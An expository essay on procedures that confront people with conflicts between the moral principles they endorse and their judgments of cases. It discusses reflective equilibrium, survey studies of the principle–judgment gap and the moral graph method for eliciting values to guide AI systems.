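# Confronting people with conflicts between their moral principles and their judgments of cases

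## What the procedure is and what counts as an inconsistency

People often accept a general moral rule but judge a particular case in a way that conflicts with it. Psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, groups that collect human values for AI systems have developed procedures that ask people which principles they accept and what they think of particular cases, show them where the two conflict, and let them revise their answers. Some do this in laboratory experiments, others in public consultations where a chatbot conducts the interview. The main dispute is over what the revisions are worth, since a person who changes an answer may have corrected a mistake or may just have been led by the questions.

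### One conflict in four steps

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked US adults to choose between pairs of AI behaviours. One of these choices could serve as a case. A user asks an AI assistant to help write a letter resigning from their job, effective immediately. The user has had a bad day at work and has limited savings and no other job lined up, but has made up their mind. The assistant can either write the letter as requested, or first go through the user's savings, the job market, health insurance and the option of a leave of absence, and then help write whatever the user decides.

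Mitic and colleagues asked only for a choice between the two. Suppose a researcher builds the full procedure around their case, with a participant called Dana. Dana first endorses a principle about how AI assistants should treat adults. She then reads about the letter and gives her verdict. The researcher puts her two answers side by side and tells her that they conflict (this is the confrontation). Finally Dana reconsiders, and may revise. Her position, written out, has three parts:

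1. Principle: an AI assistant should carry out an adult's decisions about their own life without second-guessing them.
2. Coverage claim: the resignation is such a decision, and raising savings and insurance first would be second-guessing it.
3. Verdict: the assistant should raise savings and insurance before it writes the letter.

Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. The principle and the coverage claim together imply that the assistant should just write the letter, which contradicts the verdict. Dana stated only the principle and the verdict. The researcher supplied the coverage claim, and without it there is no conflict to show her.

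She has six ways out:

- Drop the principle. Dana decides that she does not believe anything so general about AI assistants.
- Add an exception. Assistants should not second-guess adults unless the decision is hard to reverse and the person is upset.
- Change the verdict. The assistant should write the letter, even if the user may regret it. Philosophers call this biting the bullet.
- Deny the coverage claim. A resignation after one bad day is not yet a decision, Dana might argue, or a few questions about savings do not amount to second-guessing when the assistant will write the letter anyway.
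- Suspend judgment. She no longer knows what she thinks about the principle or about the case.
- Leave the conflict. She sees it, and keeps all three statements for now or for good.

An exception is harder to distinguish from a denied coverage claim than the list suggests. If Dana replies that she "meant considered decisions", she may be amending her principle in response to the confrontation, or she may be reporting what she had in mind all along, in which case she never had a conflict. Her final answer will look the same either way, so a researcher who wants to know which happened has to ask her.

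Many studies offer participants only some of these ways to resolve the conflict. If a survey shows them only the case again, the only revision it can record is a changed verdict. A forced choice between two behaviours doesn't let them suspend judgment. So a report that most participants gave up their verdict means little unless we know what else they could have given up.

### Three things that go by the name of inconsistency

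Dana has a principle–verdict conflict because she accepts a principle that implies one answer to a case, but she gives a different answer herself.

A case–case inconsistency involves no principle; a person gives different verdicts on two cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way. The clearest examples change only how a case is presented, and the resignation study contains one. Mitic and colleagues showed each of their ten scenarios twice, with the options in reversed order. On average, participants made the same choice both times in about 79 percent of scenarios. The researchers interpreted the flips as a sign that participants found the two options about equally good, rather than as plain error. Participants spent nine seconds longer on the scenarios where they flipped, and flips were more common in the scenarios that took people longer, as one would expect if they were indifferent.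 Someone who is indifferent between two options can pick each one once without contradicting herself.

When two cases differ in more than presentation, anyone who alleges an inconsistency needs the further premise that the differences do not matter morally. This premise has the same role as the coverage claim, and the participant can deny it in the same way.

Researchers also speak of inconsistency when people's verdicts clash with a principle that somebody else holds, which is far from Dana's situation. For example, Luptakova and Voorhoeve's London School of Economics survey, *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (2023), examined two features of the principles that health authorities commonly use to set priorities. When two groups of patients are equally large, the authorities put the more severely ill first. When group sizes vary, a large enough number of small ailments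 can outweigh a death under these principles.

The 389 UK respondents compared three conditions: a nail disease that causes minor discomfort, paraplegia, and a fatal autoimmune disorder. They advised a health director who could fund only one of two programmes, each curing 100 people. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding, or that no number would be enough. Forty-four percent did not always prioritise by severity, mostly because they gave the two programmes equal priority. Another 33 percent prioritised by severity but thought only substantial harms could add up to outweigh a life, and 12 percent always put saving lives first. In all, 88 percent departed somewhere from the principles in use.

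Luptakova and Voorhoeve did not ask respondents whether they accepted priority by severity, and did not show them a conflict. The 44 percent is therefore not a measure of public confusion, and every respondent may have been consistent. The researchers point out that on the philosopher John Taurek's position, a rescuer may permissibly treat the paraplegia and fatal-disorder programmes alike, and they estimate that this position could account for around 20 percent of respondents. Their conclusion is about the legitimacy of the health authorities, and they seem right that the authorities cannot assume that the public backs their principles.

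The survey also takes unusual care to check that the principle applies to the cases as each respondent sees them. Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how hard it is to live with each condition, and excluded 53 people who did not rank the three as intended. The exclusion makes sense because someone who thinks paraplegia is worse than an early death does not violate priority by severity when they fund the paraplegia programme. Among the remaining respondents, 39 percent gave equal priority to paraplegia and the fatal disorder, but the figure fell to 29 percent once the researchers set aside people who had rated the two conditions as close in severity.

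Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Luptakova and Voorhoeve review earlier US surveys in which 12 percent of respondents gave equal priority after being reminded that the patients not chosen would go untreated, compared with 43 percent when asked which group benefited more.

*Inconsistency in moral judgements* (Luptáková 2025), a doctoral thesis that reports a survey of the same size and design, uses "case–principle inconsistency" for departures from established priority-setting principles and "case–case inconsistency" for mismatches between a person's own answers to similar cases. The first term could be taken to describe conflicts like Dana's, but it refers to conflicts with other people's principles.

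### Reflective equilibrium, and who does the revising

Dana is working towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and verdicts fit together after the person has adjusted each in light of the other. Nelson Goodman described the idea for logic in the 1950s. On his account, we justify rules of inference by checking them against the inferences we accept, and we reject an inference when it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls sketched a similar decision procedure for ethics in 1951 and gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

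The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls's method usually begins with considered judgments, which people make when they know the relevant facts, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain from the answer. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that match these initial judgments and allows only minor corrections to them. In the wide version, which Rawls doubted anyone could complete, the person considers a broad range of rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology or personal identity, and may overturn any initial judgment.

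A survey with one principle and one case is at most a single step of the narrow version. It also differs from Rawls's method in where the principle comes from. For Rawls, principles are candidate descriptions of a moral outlook that the person already has. Dana's principle came from a researcher's list and she agreed to it. If she drops it ten minutes later, she may have changed her mind, or she may only have noticed that it described her badly to begin with. (Whether reaching equilibrium gives anyone a reason to believe the result is a separate dispute.)

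Dana both holds the conflicting views and resolves the conflict, but in some proposals other people resolve it. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) ask what policymakers should do with the Moral Machine study, which gathered about 40 million data points on whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents favoured the many over the few and the young over the old, but also people of high social status over people of low status. Savulescu and colleagues argue that a government should neither program cars to match these preferences nor ignore them.

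In this procedure, analysts first screen the data on people's preferences, removing answers that reflect prejudice, passing moods or the wording of the question, and giving more weight to what people do than to what they say. Deliberators then compare the remaining preferences with the leading ethical theories and with accepted guidelines. The more of these a preference fits, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy. The deliberators do not revise the theories in turn, because they want a defensible policy for one technology, not a settled moral theory.

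Members of the public can sit among the deliberators, but the people who answered the survey do not get their answers back to reconsider. A respondent who would spare the executive before the homeless man never learns that the analysts have discarded that preference, and has no chance to defend, qualify or withdraw it. Unlike Dana, the respondent also cannot object that the analysts have misread which principle applies. This may be a sensible way to make policy, but it yields no evidence about what people do when they face their own conflicts.

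### Endorsing a rule and rejecting what it implies

Conflicts between principles and judgments of cases matter in practice to people who write rules for AI behaviour, because some of them ask the public which rules it accepts, and general rules are easy to accept. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), for example, participants saw three principles for a chatbot, one at a time, and rated whether they agreed with each and whether it would be appropriate for governing AI. The sample principle in the instructions called for "informative and balanced perspectives", which hardly anyone opposes.

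*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the worry to constitutional AI, a training method in which a list of written principles guides a model's behaviour. It argues that most people will agree that an AI should "respect autonomy" without ever having considered the matter, so a model trained on the principle may satisfy something that people do not value. As a remedy, it suggests giving people forced trade-offs and checking whether the principles they endorse in the abstract predict their judgments of concrete cases.

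Of several recent studies that come close to that test, the most direct is *Potential for Harm and Privacy Are Top AI Ethics Concerns* (Grassini, Taha Mamsheli and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a representative sample of 300 UK adults. The same people rated the importance of five principles (fairness, transparency, privacy, avoiding harm and accountability) and judged how ethical six uses of AI were, from medical diagnosis to autonomous weapons. How strongly a person endorsed a principle did not predict how they judged the matching scenario. This gap does not show that the respondents contradicted themselves. Nearly everyone endorsed all five principles strongly, so the ratings varied too little to predict much. Grassini and colleagues also suggest that people weigh several concerns at once in a concrete case, so a person can value privacy highly and still approve of a diagnostic tool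 that puts some of it at risk.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used a different method and found a link almost as weak. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in a standard questionnaire about their general values and later ranked the values that mattered to them in specific situations. For any pair of values, a person's questionnaire answers and situational ranking agreed on the order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of the mismatch may be measurement error, since the researchers used a language model to translate the situational values into the questionnaire's categories. Some of it reflects priorities that changed with the context, which is not an inconsistency. On average, participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and rights but well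 below it in questions about their own lives, and a single general ranking cannot represent both orders.

Some gaps between principle and judgment appear between different people rather than within one person. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they want from AI. In their own experiments, users rated an assistant instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than three more agreeable versions. Different people answered the survey and used the assistants, so the results do not show that any one person holds both views.

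*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives anyone planning a confrontation the strongest reason for caution. The researchers reanalysed data from 1,396 people who had stated how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and had then rated 29,347 answers. They tested whether people who cared more about a quality rewarded it more, and the result depended on how they decided which answers had the quality. When they measured the text, for example by counting an answer as more factual and informative if it contained more numbers and capitalised words, they found on average no detectable link between stated priorities and ratings. When they instead used other participants' impressions of the model that had produced the answer, they found a link that was small, under one point on a 100-point scale, but clearly distinguishable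 from zero.

Both analyses used the same participant priorities and ratings. Only the coverage claim changed, from one based on word counts to one closer to what people mean by "factual". If someone had confronted these participants with the word counts, many would have been told that they were betraying their own priorities, and they could rightly have replied that the researcher had misunderstood the priority.

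Even a rule that developers already use may not apply to a given case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) applied the original list of constitutional AI principles to pairs of answers that people had compared. In more than half of the comparisons, each principle was either irrelevant or favored neither answer. For most pairs of answers, then, such a rule doesn't imply which one is better, so a participant who fully endorses the rule can't contradict it by choosing either answer.

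## The view that revisions correct people's own mistakes

Suppose Dana agrees that asking about savings and insurance would second-guess the user, and decides that the assistant should write the letter after all. On the most favourable view of the procedure, her first verdict was a mistake by her own standards, and the confrontation helped her correct it. On this view, she would have given the second answer at the start if she had thought it through.

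Philosophers and decision theorists have each defended parts of this view. Their combined argument has four premises:

1. First answers contain slips. People answer quickly, overlook a fact or forget an obvious exception, so an answer can miss what the person really thinks. Critics who believe that the procedure manufactures its revisions reply that there was often no settled opinion to miss.
2. People want to treat like cases alike, and to judge cases by the principles they accept. Experiments on choice rules have tested a version of this by asking people whether they regard breaking a rule they endorse as a mistake.
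3. A conflict therefore shows that something in the person's answers is wrong by their own standards. Experiments on repeated moral judgments bear on this premise, because people might change just as many answers if they took a second look and nobody mentioned a conflict. Those who would leave some inconsistencies alone add that a person can remove a conflict by giving up the answer that was right, since coherent views can be wrong.
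4. The person who gave the answers is best placed to say what is wrong with them. The disputes over steering, and over whether people should give up the principle or the verdict, concern this premise.

On this view, the revised answers represent the person better than the first ones did. This is a modest conclusion, because the new answers can do that without being wiser or closer to the moral truth.

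### Why a second answer might be better

Rawls dealt with slips by counting only considered judgments, those in which our moral capacities are "most likely to be displayed without distortion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He required people to be informed, calm and disinterested, and he set aside judgments they make with hesitation. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, also excludes judgments that change over time. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, also rules out those that rest on a faulty inference or a factual error.

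First answers to a survey can fail on several of these counts. Dana may have skimmed the scenario and missed that the user has no other job lined up, or she may have picked the option that sounded kinder and been ready to pick the other one the next day. The confrontation gives her a reason to reread the case and compare it with her principle, perhaps for the first time. Her verdict has then either survived an objection or been changed after she compared it with something else she believes.

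The improvement is not guaranteed. A confrontation gives Dana a chance to think but no new facts about resignations, and someone who has just heard that she contradicted herself may be flustered or keen to save face. By Rawls's standards, either reaction is a reason to distrust an answer she gives on the spot and to ask her again another day.

It is also unclear what the revised answer is supposed to represent. In 1974 Rawls described moral theory as the study of the moral conceptions that people "hold, or would hold, under suitably defined conditions". If Dana already holds a view and her first answer misreported it, revising the answer is a correction. But what she *would* hold after enough reflection could be quite different from anything she believes now. Rawls allowed for this. He thought people may want to change their considered judgments once they see the principles behind them, even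 when the principles fit the judgments perfectly.

Knight uses the philosopher Michael DePaul's distinction between a conservative and a radical way of seeking reflective equilibrium. In the conservative version, people revise their beliefs only to remove incoherence, and how strongly they were committed to each belief at the start determines every revision. DePaul remarks that once someone has recorded those commitments, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In the radical version, people may change any judgment when reflection suggests it, however firmly they held it, and even a film about lives unlike their own can legitimately lead them to do so. Knight prefers the radical version because the conservative one seems to assume that we begin moral inquiry with all the moral truth we will ever have.

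He may be right about moral inquiry, but the claim that revisions correct slips fits the conservative reading better. A new answer can represent Dana more accurately only if it matches something that was already true of her before the confrontation. If the interview converts her to a new view, she has not corrected a slip, though she may have learned something.

### How people reason from one case to another

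In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give a detailed account of why people want to treat like cases alike and how they act on that desire. They call the process moral consistency reasoning, in which a person changes a moral judgment because she has judged a relevantly similar case differently. Campbell and Kumar mean to describe how people resolve inconsistencies and also to set a standard for how they should.

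One of their examples comes from Norway under Nazi occupation. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapses snow-blind at a family's door. They start to nurse him, then realise that the Nazis will murder them if they discover the rescue. The mother very reluctantly concludes that they have to give him up. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She finds the idea of that family surrendering Marius repellent, and neither she nor the others can find a morally relevant difference between the two cases. They decide to do all they can to save Jan.

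Campbell and Kumar start from the common distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive, emotional responses and slow, deliberate reasoning. Applied to the mother, their steps run roughly like this:

1. She responds intuitively to each case. Surrendering Jan seems terrible but necessary, and surrendering Marius seems unthinkable.
2. She notices, by deliberate reasoning, that the cases are similar and her responses opposed. She looks for a difference that would justify this, such as the fact that Jan is a stranger.
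3. She checks that difference against her intuitions. If it does not seem to matter morally, she now feels the inconsistency and wants to resolve it.
4. She either revises the response she finds less tenable or proposes another difference.
5. If she proposes another difference, she imagines new cases that test it and goes back to the start.

Peter Singer's argument about famine relief confronts people with a conflict in their moral views, then with a second one if they try to explain away the first. Singer asks why people who would ruin their clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond think it acceptable to spend money on luxuries when it could feed a starving child abroad. Someone may answer that many other people could help the starving child. Singer then imagines other people around the pond, all doing nothing, and argues that their inaction doesn't release anyone from the duty to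 save the drowning child.

Campbell and Kumar think people have two motives for reasoning this way. Inconsistency threatens a person's sense of her own integrity, and it makes her unpredictable to others, who may stop trusting her. The wish to seem trustworthy complicates the correction view, because it could also lead a participant to revise her answers just to look consistent to the researcher.

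Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, make larger claims for this kind of reasoning. Many people think it is wrong to support cruelty to dogs and cats, and some of them become vegetarians when they can find no relevant difference between pets and the pigs and cows on factory farms. Many straight people discovered that a friend or relative was gay, saw nothing objectionable about that person, and concluded there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. Kumar and May cite a very large study in which anti-gay bias fell by 33 percent in a decade. That is a large fall, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from reasoning and how much from familiarity.

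Kumar and May also reinterpret a well-known result about runaway trolleys. People who first judge it wrong to push someone off a footbridge to save five others become more likely to condemn pulling a lever that would divert the trolley onto one person. Kumar and May think that these participants are probably treating like cases alike, though psychologists often call the result an irrational order effect. Even if Kumar and May are right, the result casts some doubt on the claim that people correct their own mistakes. Most people who consider the lever case alone approve of pulling the lever, so a person's verdict on it can depend on which case she sees first. A wish for consistency gives her a reason to make her two verdicts match, but no reason to think that approving of pulling the lever would have been a mistake.

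In all these examples people compare one case with another, whereas Dana's conflict is between a verdict and a principle. Kumar and May think principles can change what people do. In one experiment, students who studied an argument for vegetarianism bought slightly fewer meals with meat over the following weeks than students who studied an argument for charitable giving. But Kumar and May warn that people can easily use principles to rationalize. People can read a principle strictly to condemn what they already dislike and loosely to excuse what they want to do, and when several principles apply, they can pick the convenient one. When Dana denies that a few questions about savings count as second-guessing, she could be clarifying what she meant or protecting a verdict she likes.

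### When breaking a rule is a mistake

Even someone who cares about consistency may not care about every kind of it. Economists faced this problem when experiments showed that people regularly break the axioms of rational choice, and they had to decide whether the people or the axioms were at fault. Gilboa (2011), in *Problems in Decision Theory*, leaves the decision to the people. On a definition he developed with David Schmeidler, behaviour is irrational for someone if she wishes to change it after a theorist has taken her through the analysis, and rational if she does not. Gilboa (2014) words the test differently in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, calling behaviour irrational for a person if she feels uneasy or embarrassed when she sees it analysed.

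The theorist may not bring in new facts, since a person who regrets a lost bet need not have been irrational to place it. The analysis must also be one that she could have done herself. Gilboa points out that chess has an optimal way to play but no practical method for finding it, so few players would be embarrassed to miss it. He contrasts this with framing effects, where people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. He writes that students in many of his classes showed these effects, and none tried to defend their choices. This is suggestive, but the students may have been deferring to their professor.

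The two wordings can give different results for the same person. Dana might feel embarrassed but stand by both her answers, or she might change one without feeling embarrassed. The 2011 version is easier to use in a survey, because a researcher can let participants change an answer and see whether they do. Gilboa concedes that it is unclear how to measure embarrassment, or whether people's expressions of it can be manipulated.

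Gilboa also accepts the odd consequence that the same choices can be irrational for one person and rational for another. For example, two people, A and B, make the same pair of choices between gambles, and their choices break the independence axiom, which says that a component common to both gambles should not affect which one a person prefers. A theorist explains the axiom. A understands it and wants to change her choices, but B does not understand it. By Gilboa's definition, A was irrational and B was rational. In a moral survey, then, a participant who keeps her answers may have considered the conflict and found it harmless, or she may not have understood the explanation. A researcher has to check that she understood it before concluding that she made no mistake.

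Gilboa defends the definition as useful. If most people want to change their choices once they understand a rule, it makes sense to teach them the rule. If they don't, education will not help, and the theorist should change the theory. This standard is demanding for the correction view because it lets participants overrule the researcher about whether there was a mistake. It also leaves open which of Dana's answers was mistaken. She may be glad to have seen the conflict and find, on reflection, that she could accept either resolution.

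### Who should decide which answer to give up

Knight argues that people should consider what others think, partly to learn how their own social position has shaped their views, but must make the final decision themselves. Shared opinion can rest on factual error, self-interest or brute strength, and people could not use moral theory to criticise that opinion if they simply deferred to it.

Knight objects to discarding hesitant judgments in advance. Suppose someone agrees with what one principle implies in each of ten cases, but without much confidence, and agrees with a rival principle in only one case, with complete confidence. If a researcher discards the hesitant judgments, the rival principle wins because of a single case. Perhaps that one judgment should outweigh the other ten, but Knight thinks the person should decide that.

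Some ethicists make a similar argument about public consultations. They argue that the more considered a judgment is, the better the reason policymakers need for setting it aside. Analysts who screen the public's preferences, as Savulescu and colleagues propose, cannot know how respondents would respond to objections. Someone might believe, for example, that no number of mild headaches could be worse than one death. An analyst may discard this belief because it has awkward implications. The person herself might give it up for the same reason, or she might accept the implications and defend them. The only way to test her view fairly is to put the objection to her, for instance in a well-moderated discussion group or a citizens' panel.

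By this reasoning, the conclusions of a small panel can deserve more weight in moral argument than the millions of quick choices in the Moral Machine data. A view's popularity does not make up for a lack of reflection, since people may share the view because nobody around them has questioned it. Judgments about familiar situations deserve more weight, since people have usually had to think about those situations. But the argument does not make each person the final judge of her own views. Its defenders would discard a racist judgment however carefully someone had considered it, because it conflicts with the equal standing of persons, which was a reason for consulting the public.

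People also need help to see their own conflicts. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* reports two experiments, with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people. Participants spotted inconsistencies in other people's moral judgments more readily than in their own. They spent longer reviewing others' answers, but this explained only a fraction of the difference. Dana may therefore have trouble noticing that her answers conflict and still know better than anyone else which one she would rather give up. The correction view requires only that she know which one to give up, though whoever points out the conflict could influence what she does about it.

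### What the view predicts

Aguiar, Gaitán and Rodríguez-López (2014), in *Robust intuitions, experimental ethics, and experimental economics*, proposed bringing reflective equilibrium into the laboratory. They were replying to the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who had argued that experimental philosophy cannot identify people's robust intuitions. They agreed that the field relies too much on questionnaires and short scenarios, and recommended adding behavioural experiments borrowed from economics to find out what people understand by notions such as fairness and moral responsibility. They also expected such experiments to help model how people reach a reflective equilibrium. Behaviour would be a useful check on the correction view, because a revised answer that represents someone better should also be a better guide to what she does.

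The view makes four predictions about the revisions. They should be frequent among people who accept the coverage claim, because those people have slips to correct and a motive to correct them. Participants should endorse their revisions, so Dana should be able to say what was wrong with her old answer, not just click on a new one. The revisions should last, so if Dana has found out what she thinks, she should give the same answer a month later without a reminder. She should also apply it to similar cases that nobody has discussed with her.

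The fact that people often revise their answers is weak evidence for this view, because a procedure that pushed them into new answers would also produce many revisions. It is better evidence if people endorse their revisions and stick to them, but they can also grow attached to an answer that someone else led them to. The view's most telling prediction is that revisions should not depend on who conducts the interview. If most participants drop the principle with one facilitator, while most similar participants change their judgment of the case with another, it is hard to maintain that both groups were just correcting their own mistakes.

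## The view that good revisions are gains in wisdom, and how the moral graph measures them

Suppose Dana revises her answers in a way the correction view has trouble describing. After thinking about the resignation letter, she drops her principle against second-guessing. She says she cares about people running their own lives, and that an assistant supports this better if it helps them see what they are choosing. She had never thought of this before the interview, so she is not recovering a view she already held. But she thinks her new answer is better than her old one, and she can explain why.

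On a second view of the procedure, Dana may have become wiser. A revision is an improvement if the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. People can compare two values in this way without agreeing on a complete moral theory. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) took this idea from two philosophers and turned it into a voting procedure for collecting the values that should guide AI systems. They tried it on 500 Americans.

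The claim that a revision is a gain in wisdom needs more evidence than the correction view does. The evidence has to show that the new value is better than the old one, and a person's preference for it is not enough, because people can prefer a new value that is no better.

### Judging the move from one view to another

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues against the view that reason cannot settle moral disagreements. Abortion seems to support that view, since one side finds it obvious that the foetus is not a person, the other that killing it is murder, and neither can persuade the other. Taylor agrees that no argument will persuade someone who rejects its basic premise with complete clarity, but he thinks people seldom hold their moral positions that clearly. Even the Nazis did not openly deny that killing people is wrong. They claimed that their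 victims were not really human, or had committed terrible crimes. An argument can start from what such people already accept and show that their excuses do not hold up.

Arguments of this kind often compare two views by examining the move from one to the other. In Aristotelian physics nothing moves without a mover, so its defenders struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's physics explained both the flight and the Aristotelians' difficulty with it. Taylor, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, argues that we can describe the move from Aristotle to Galileo as a gain in understanding, and that nobody can construct a "similarly plausible narrative" of the reverse move.

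In everyday life, people can sometimes recognise a gain directly, because they know they have just removed an error. In Taylor's example, Joe is not sure that he loves Anne because he also resents her, and he has vaguely assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he sees that people can, he is sure that he loves her. He needs no theory of love to trust this new view, because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

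Taylor's moral example is Pete, who used to scream at his parents and resent his whole family. He now thinks he was assuming, without putting it into words, that the eldest child is owed something extra. He would never have endorsed that principle if he had stated it, so he drops it and regards the change as moral growth.

Pete's parents told a social worker that he felt cheated of his rights, and Pete only later adopted their description. If they were right, he has outgrown a confusion. But he would feel just as sure that he had grown if they were wrong and he had merely taken on their account of him, which should worry anyone who runs these interviews. As Taylor describes such conversations, a friend or social worker offers an interpretation, and accepting it brings about the change. The person's confidence in the change is therefore justified only as far as the evidence shows that she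 was confused to begin with.

Taylor claims only that such arguments show the new view is better than the old one, whatever turns out to be true in the end, so nobody needs a final theory. A third view may later improve on both. Taylor also accepts that some disputes, especially between very different cultures, may have no rational resolution.

Dana's change looks like a gain if she had been confusing obedience with respect. But another participant could start with Dana's final view and describe the opposite change. He used to want the assistant to talk people through their savings and insurance, until he noticed that he wanted this only when he disagreed with their decisions. He now thinks that respecting people means taking them at their word. If his story is as plausible as Dana's, neither has shown a gain by Taylor's standard.

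### Values that include other values

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, asks how people can judge that one option is better overall when they are weighing things as different as cost, health and taste. She answers that they rely, often without noticing, on a more comprehensive value that includes these considerations and determines how much each counts in the circumstances. A hiring committee, for instance, compares originality, clarity and historical sensitivity as parts of philosophical talent. Its members can disagree about whether one candidate's originality makes up for another's learning, and one of them can be wrong, because the nature of philosophical talent determines how much each quality counts.

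Many of these values have no name. Chang imagines two secretaries in 1950. They agree that a boss who demands sexual favours is worse than one who treats predatory behaviour as a joke, but they would deny that any single idea lay behind their comparisons, because nobody had yet named sexual harassment.

If values can be nameless, people might invent one whenever it suits them. Chang calls these inventions Frankenstein values and proposes a test for them. Suppose someone is asked to pick the best of three items, judging a corkscrew by its usefulness, a quadratic equation by its beauty and some sea urchin sushi by its taste. She will not know where to begin. She could announce that mathematical beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but she would be making up a rule. Nobody could say her weights were wrong, as they could if a genuine comprehensive value lay behind the comparison.

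Klingefjord and colleagues extend Chang's idea about comparing options to people who change over time. Suppose someone who has always been frank comes to live by a value that guides her on when to be frank and when to be tactful. She has gained something, provided that the new value really unites frankness and tact. Chang does not try to explain what this unity consists in, and she calls it a "deep axiological mystery" why some values form a unity and others do not. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes her case that rational choice depends on such unifying values. The lack of an explanation matters in practice because a language model can write a fluent title and summary for almost any pair of values, including pairs that have no such unity.

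### From an interview to a vote

Klingefjord and colleagues define value A as "wiser than" value B for a given person and context if, "once they learn to choose by" A, "they no longer need to choose by" B. This might be because A "clarified what was really important about" B, or because it "balanced it adequately with other important values".

They use "value" narrowly, to mean something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value.

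Their procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, works like this:

1. Interview. Each participant picks one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and won't do his homework, or someone wants to know what weapons the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
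2. Values card. GPT-4 condenses the answers into a card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant can edit. If an earlier card seems to express the same value, the participant sees that one instead and says how well it fits.
3. Clustering. GPT-4 groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other.
4. Story. For a pair of cards, GPT-4 states what both are really about, what the move from one to the other made clear, and how each item on the old card changes. It then writes a short first-person story about someone who made the move.
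5. Vote. Each participant reads three stories on themes close to their own card and answers whether the person in each story became wiser: yes, no or not sure.
6. Link. If a majority agree, the moral graph gets a link from the less wise value to the wiser one, for that context.
7. Ranking. An algorithm called PageRank turns the links into a score for each value, and the highest scores win.

One link in the trial runs from a card called Inspiring Discipline to one called Igniting Curiosity, in the context "when motivation is an issue". Under the discipline card, ChatGPT should look for role models, strategies and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. Under the curiosity card, it should look for moments when the user's eyes light up and for chances to guide the user towards their passions. GPT-4 classified both cards as being about achievement and personal growth. In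 the story it generated, the narrator used to stick to routines and strive for success, but often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research that took no discipline, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is the more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

Participants agreed that the narrator had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast this with a move from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment. They call that move a shift in focus, because the person has decided that a different good matters. Participants saw neither value as better.

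The astronomy story is about an adult with a hobby, but the parent in the original message has a son who won't do his homework. The son may be at the computer because he is already following his curiosity. A reader can agree that the narrator became wiser and still think the boy needs some discipline.

### What goes onto the cards

An interview can change what people have said before anyone votes on it. Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce their chatbot's conversation with a Christian woman whose first answer was that abortion is murder. After several questions about her life, the chatbot wrote a card called Religious Adherence, under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this should hold only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations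 with all users. She objected again, received a similar answer, and accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", after which the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

That reassurance conflicted with the project's purpose. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, the goal was a single model that works for people across ideological groups and cultures. Klingefjord and colleagues count the interview as a success because it found a less ideological value behind a slogan. But the card omits the woman's claim that the foetus has a soul and endorses something she had rejected twice.

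The Meaning Alignment Institute defends the method by pointing out that it asked how a chatbot should reply to the girl, and that people can agree on this while they disagree about abortion. It found cases where a Republican and a Democrat had put forward different values and both judged a third one wiser. This agreement is useful, but it does not show progress on the stalemate that Taylor described, because the interviews steer participants away from the claims that divide them.

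In the survey after the trial, 89.1 percent of participants said they felt well represented. A later study, *AI and My Values* (2026), is less encouraging about what language models can learn from conversation. Participants compared two charts of their values, one from a standard questionnaire and one that a language model had inferred from their chats, without knowing which was which. Three-quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. But those chats were casual, whereas the moral graph's chatbot asks about values directly and lets people correct the card.

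### How one vote travels

Google's founders devised PageRank to rank web pages. It gives more weight to a link from an important page than to one from an obscure page. Applied to a moral graph, it models a reader who starts at a random value. At each step, she follows a link to a wiser value with probability 0.85 (the damping factor) and otherwise jumps to any value at random. If no link leads onward, she always jumps. A value's score is the share of her time that she spends on it.

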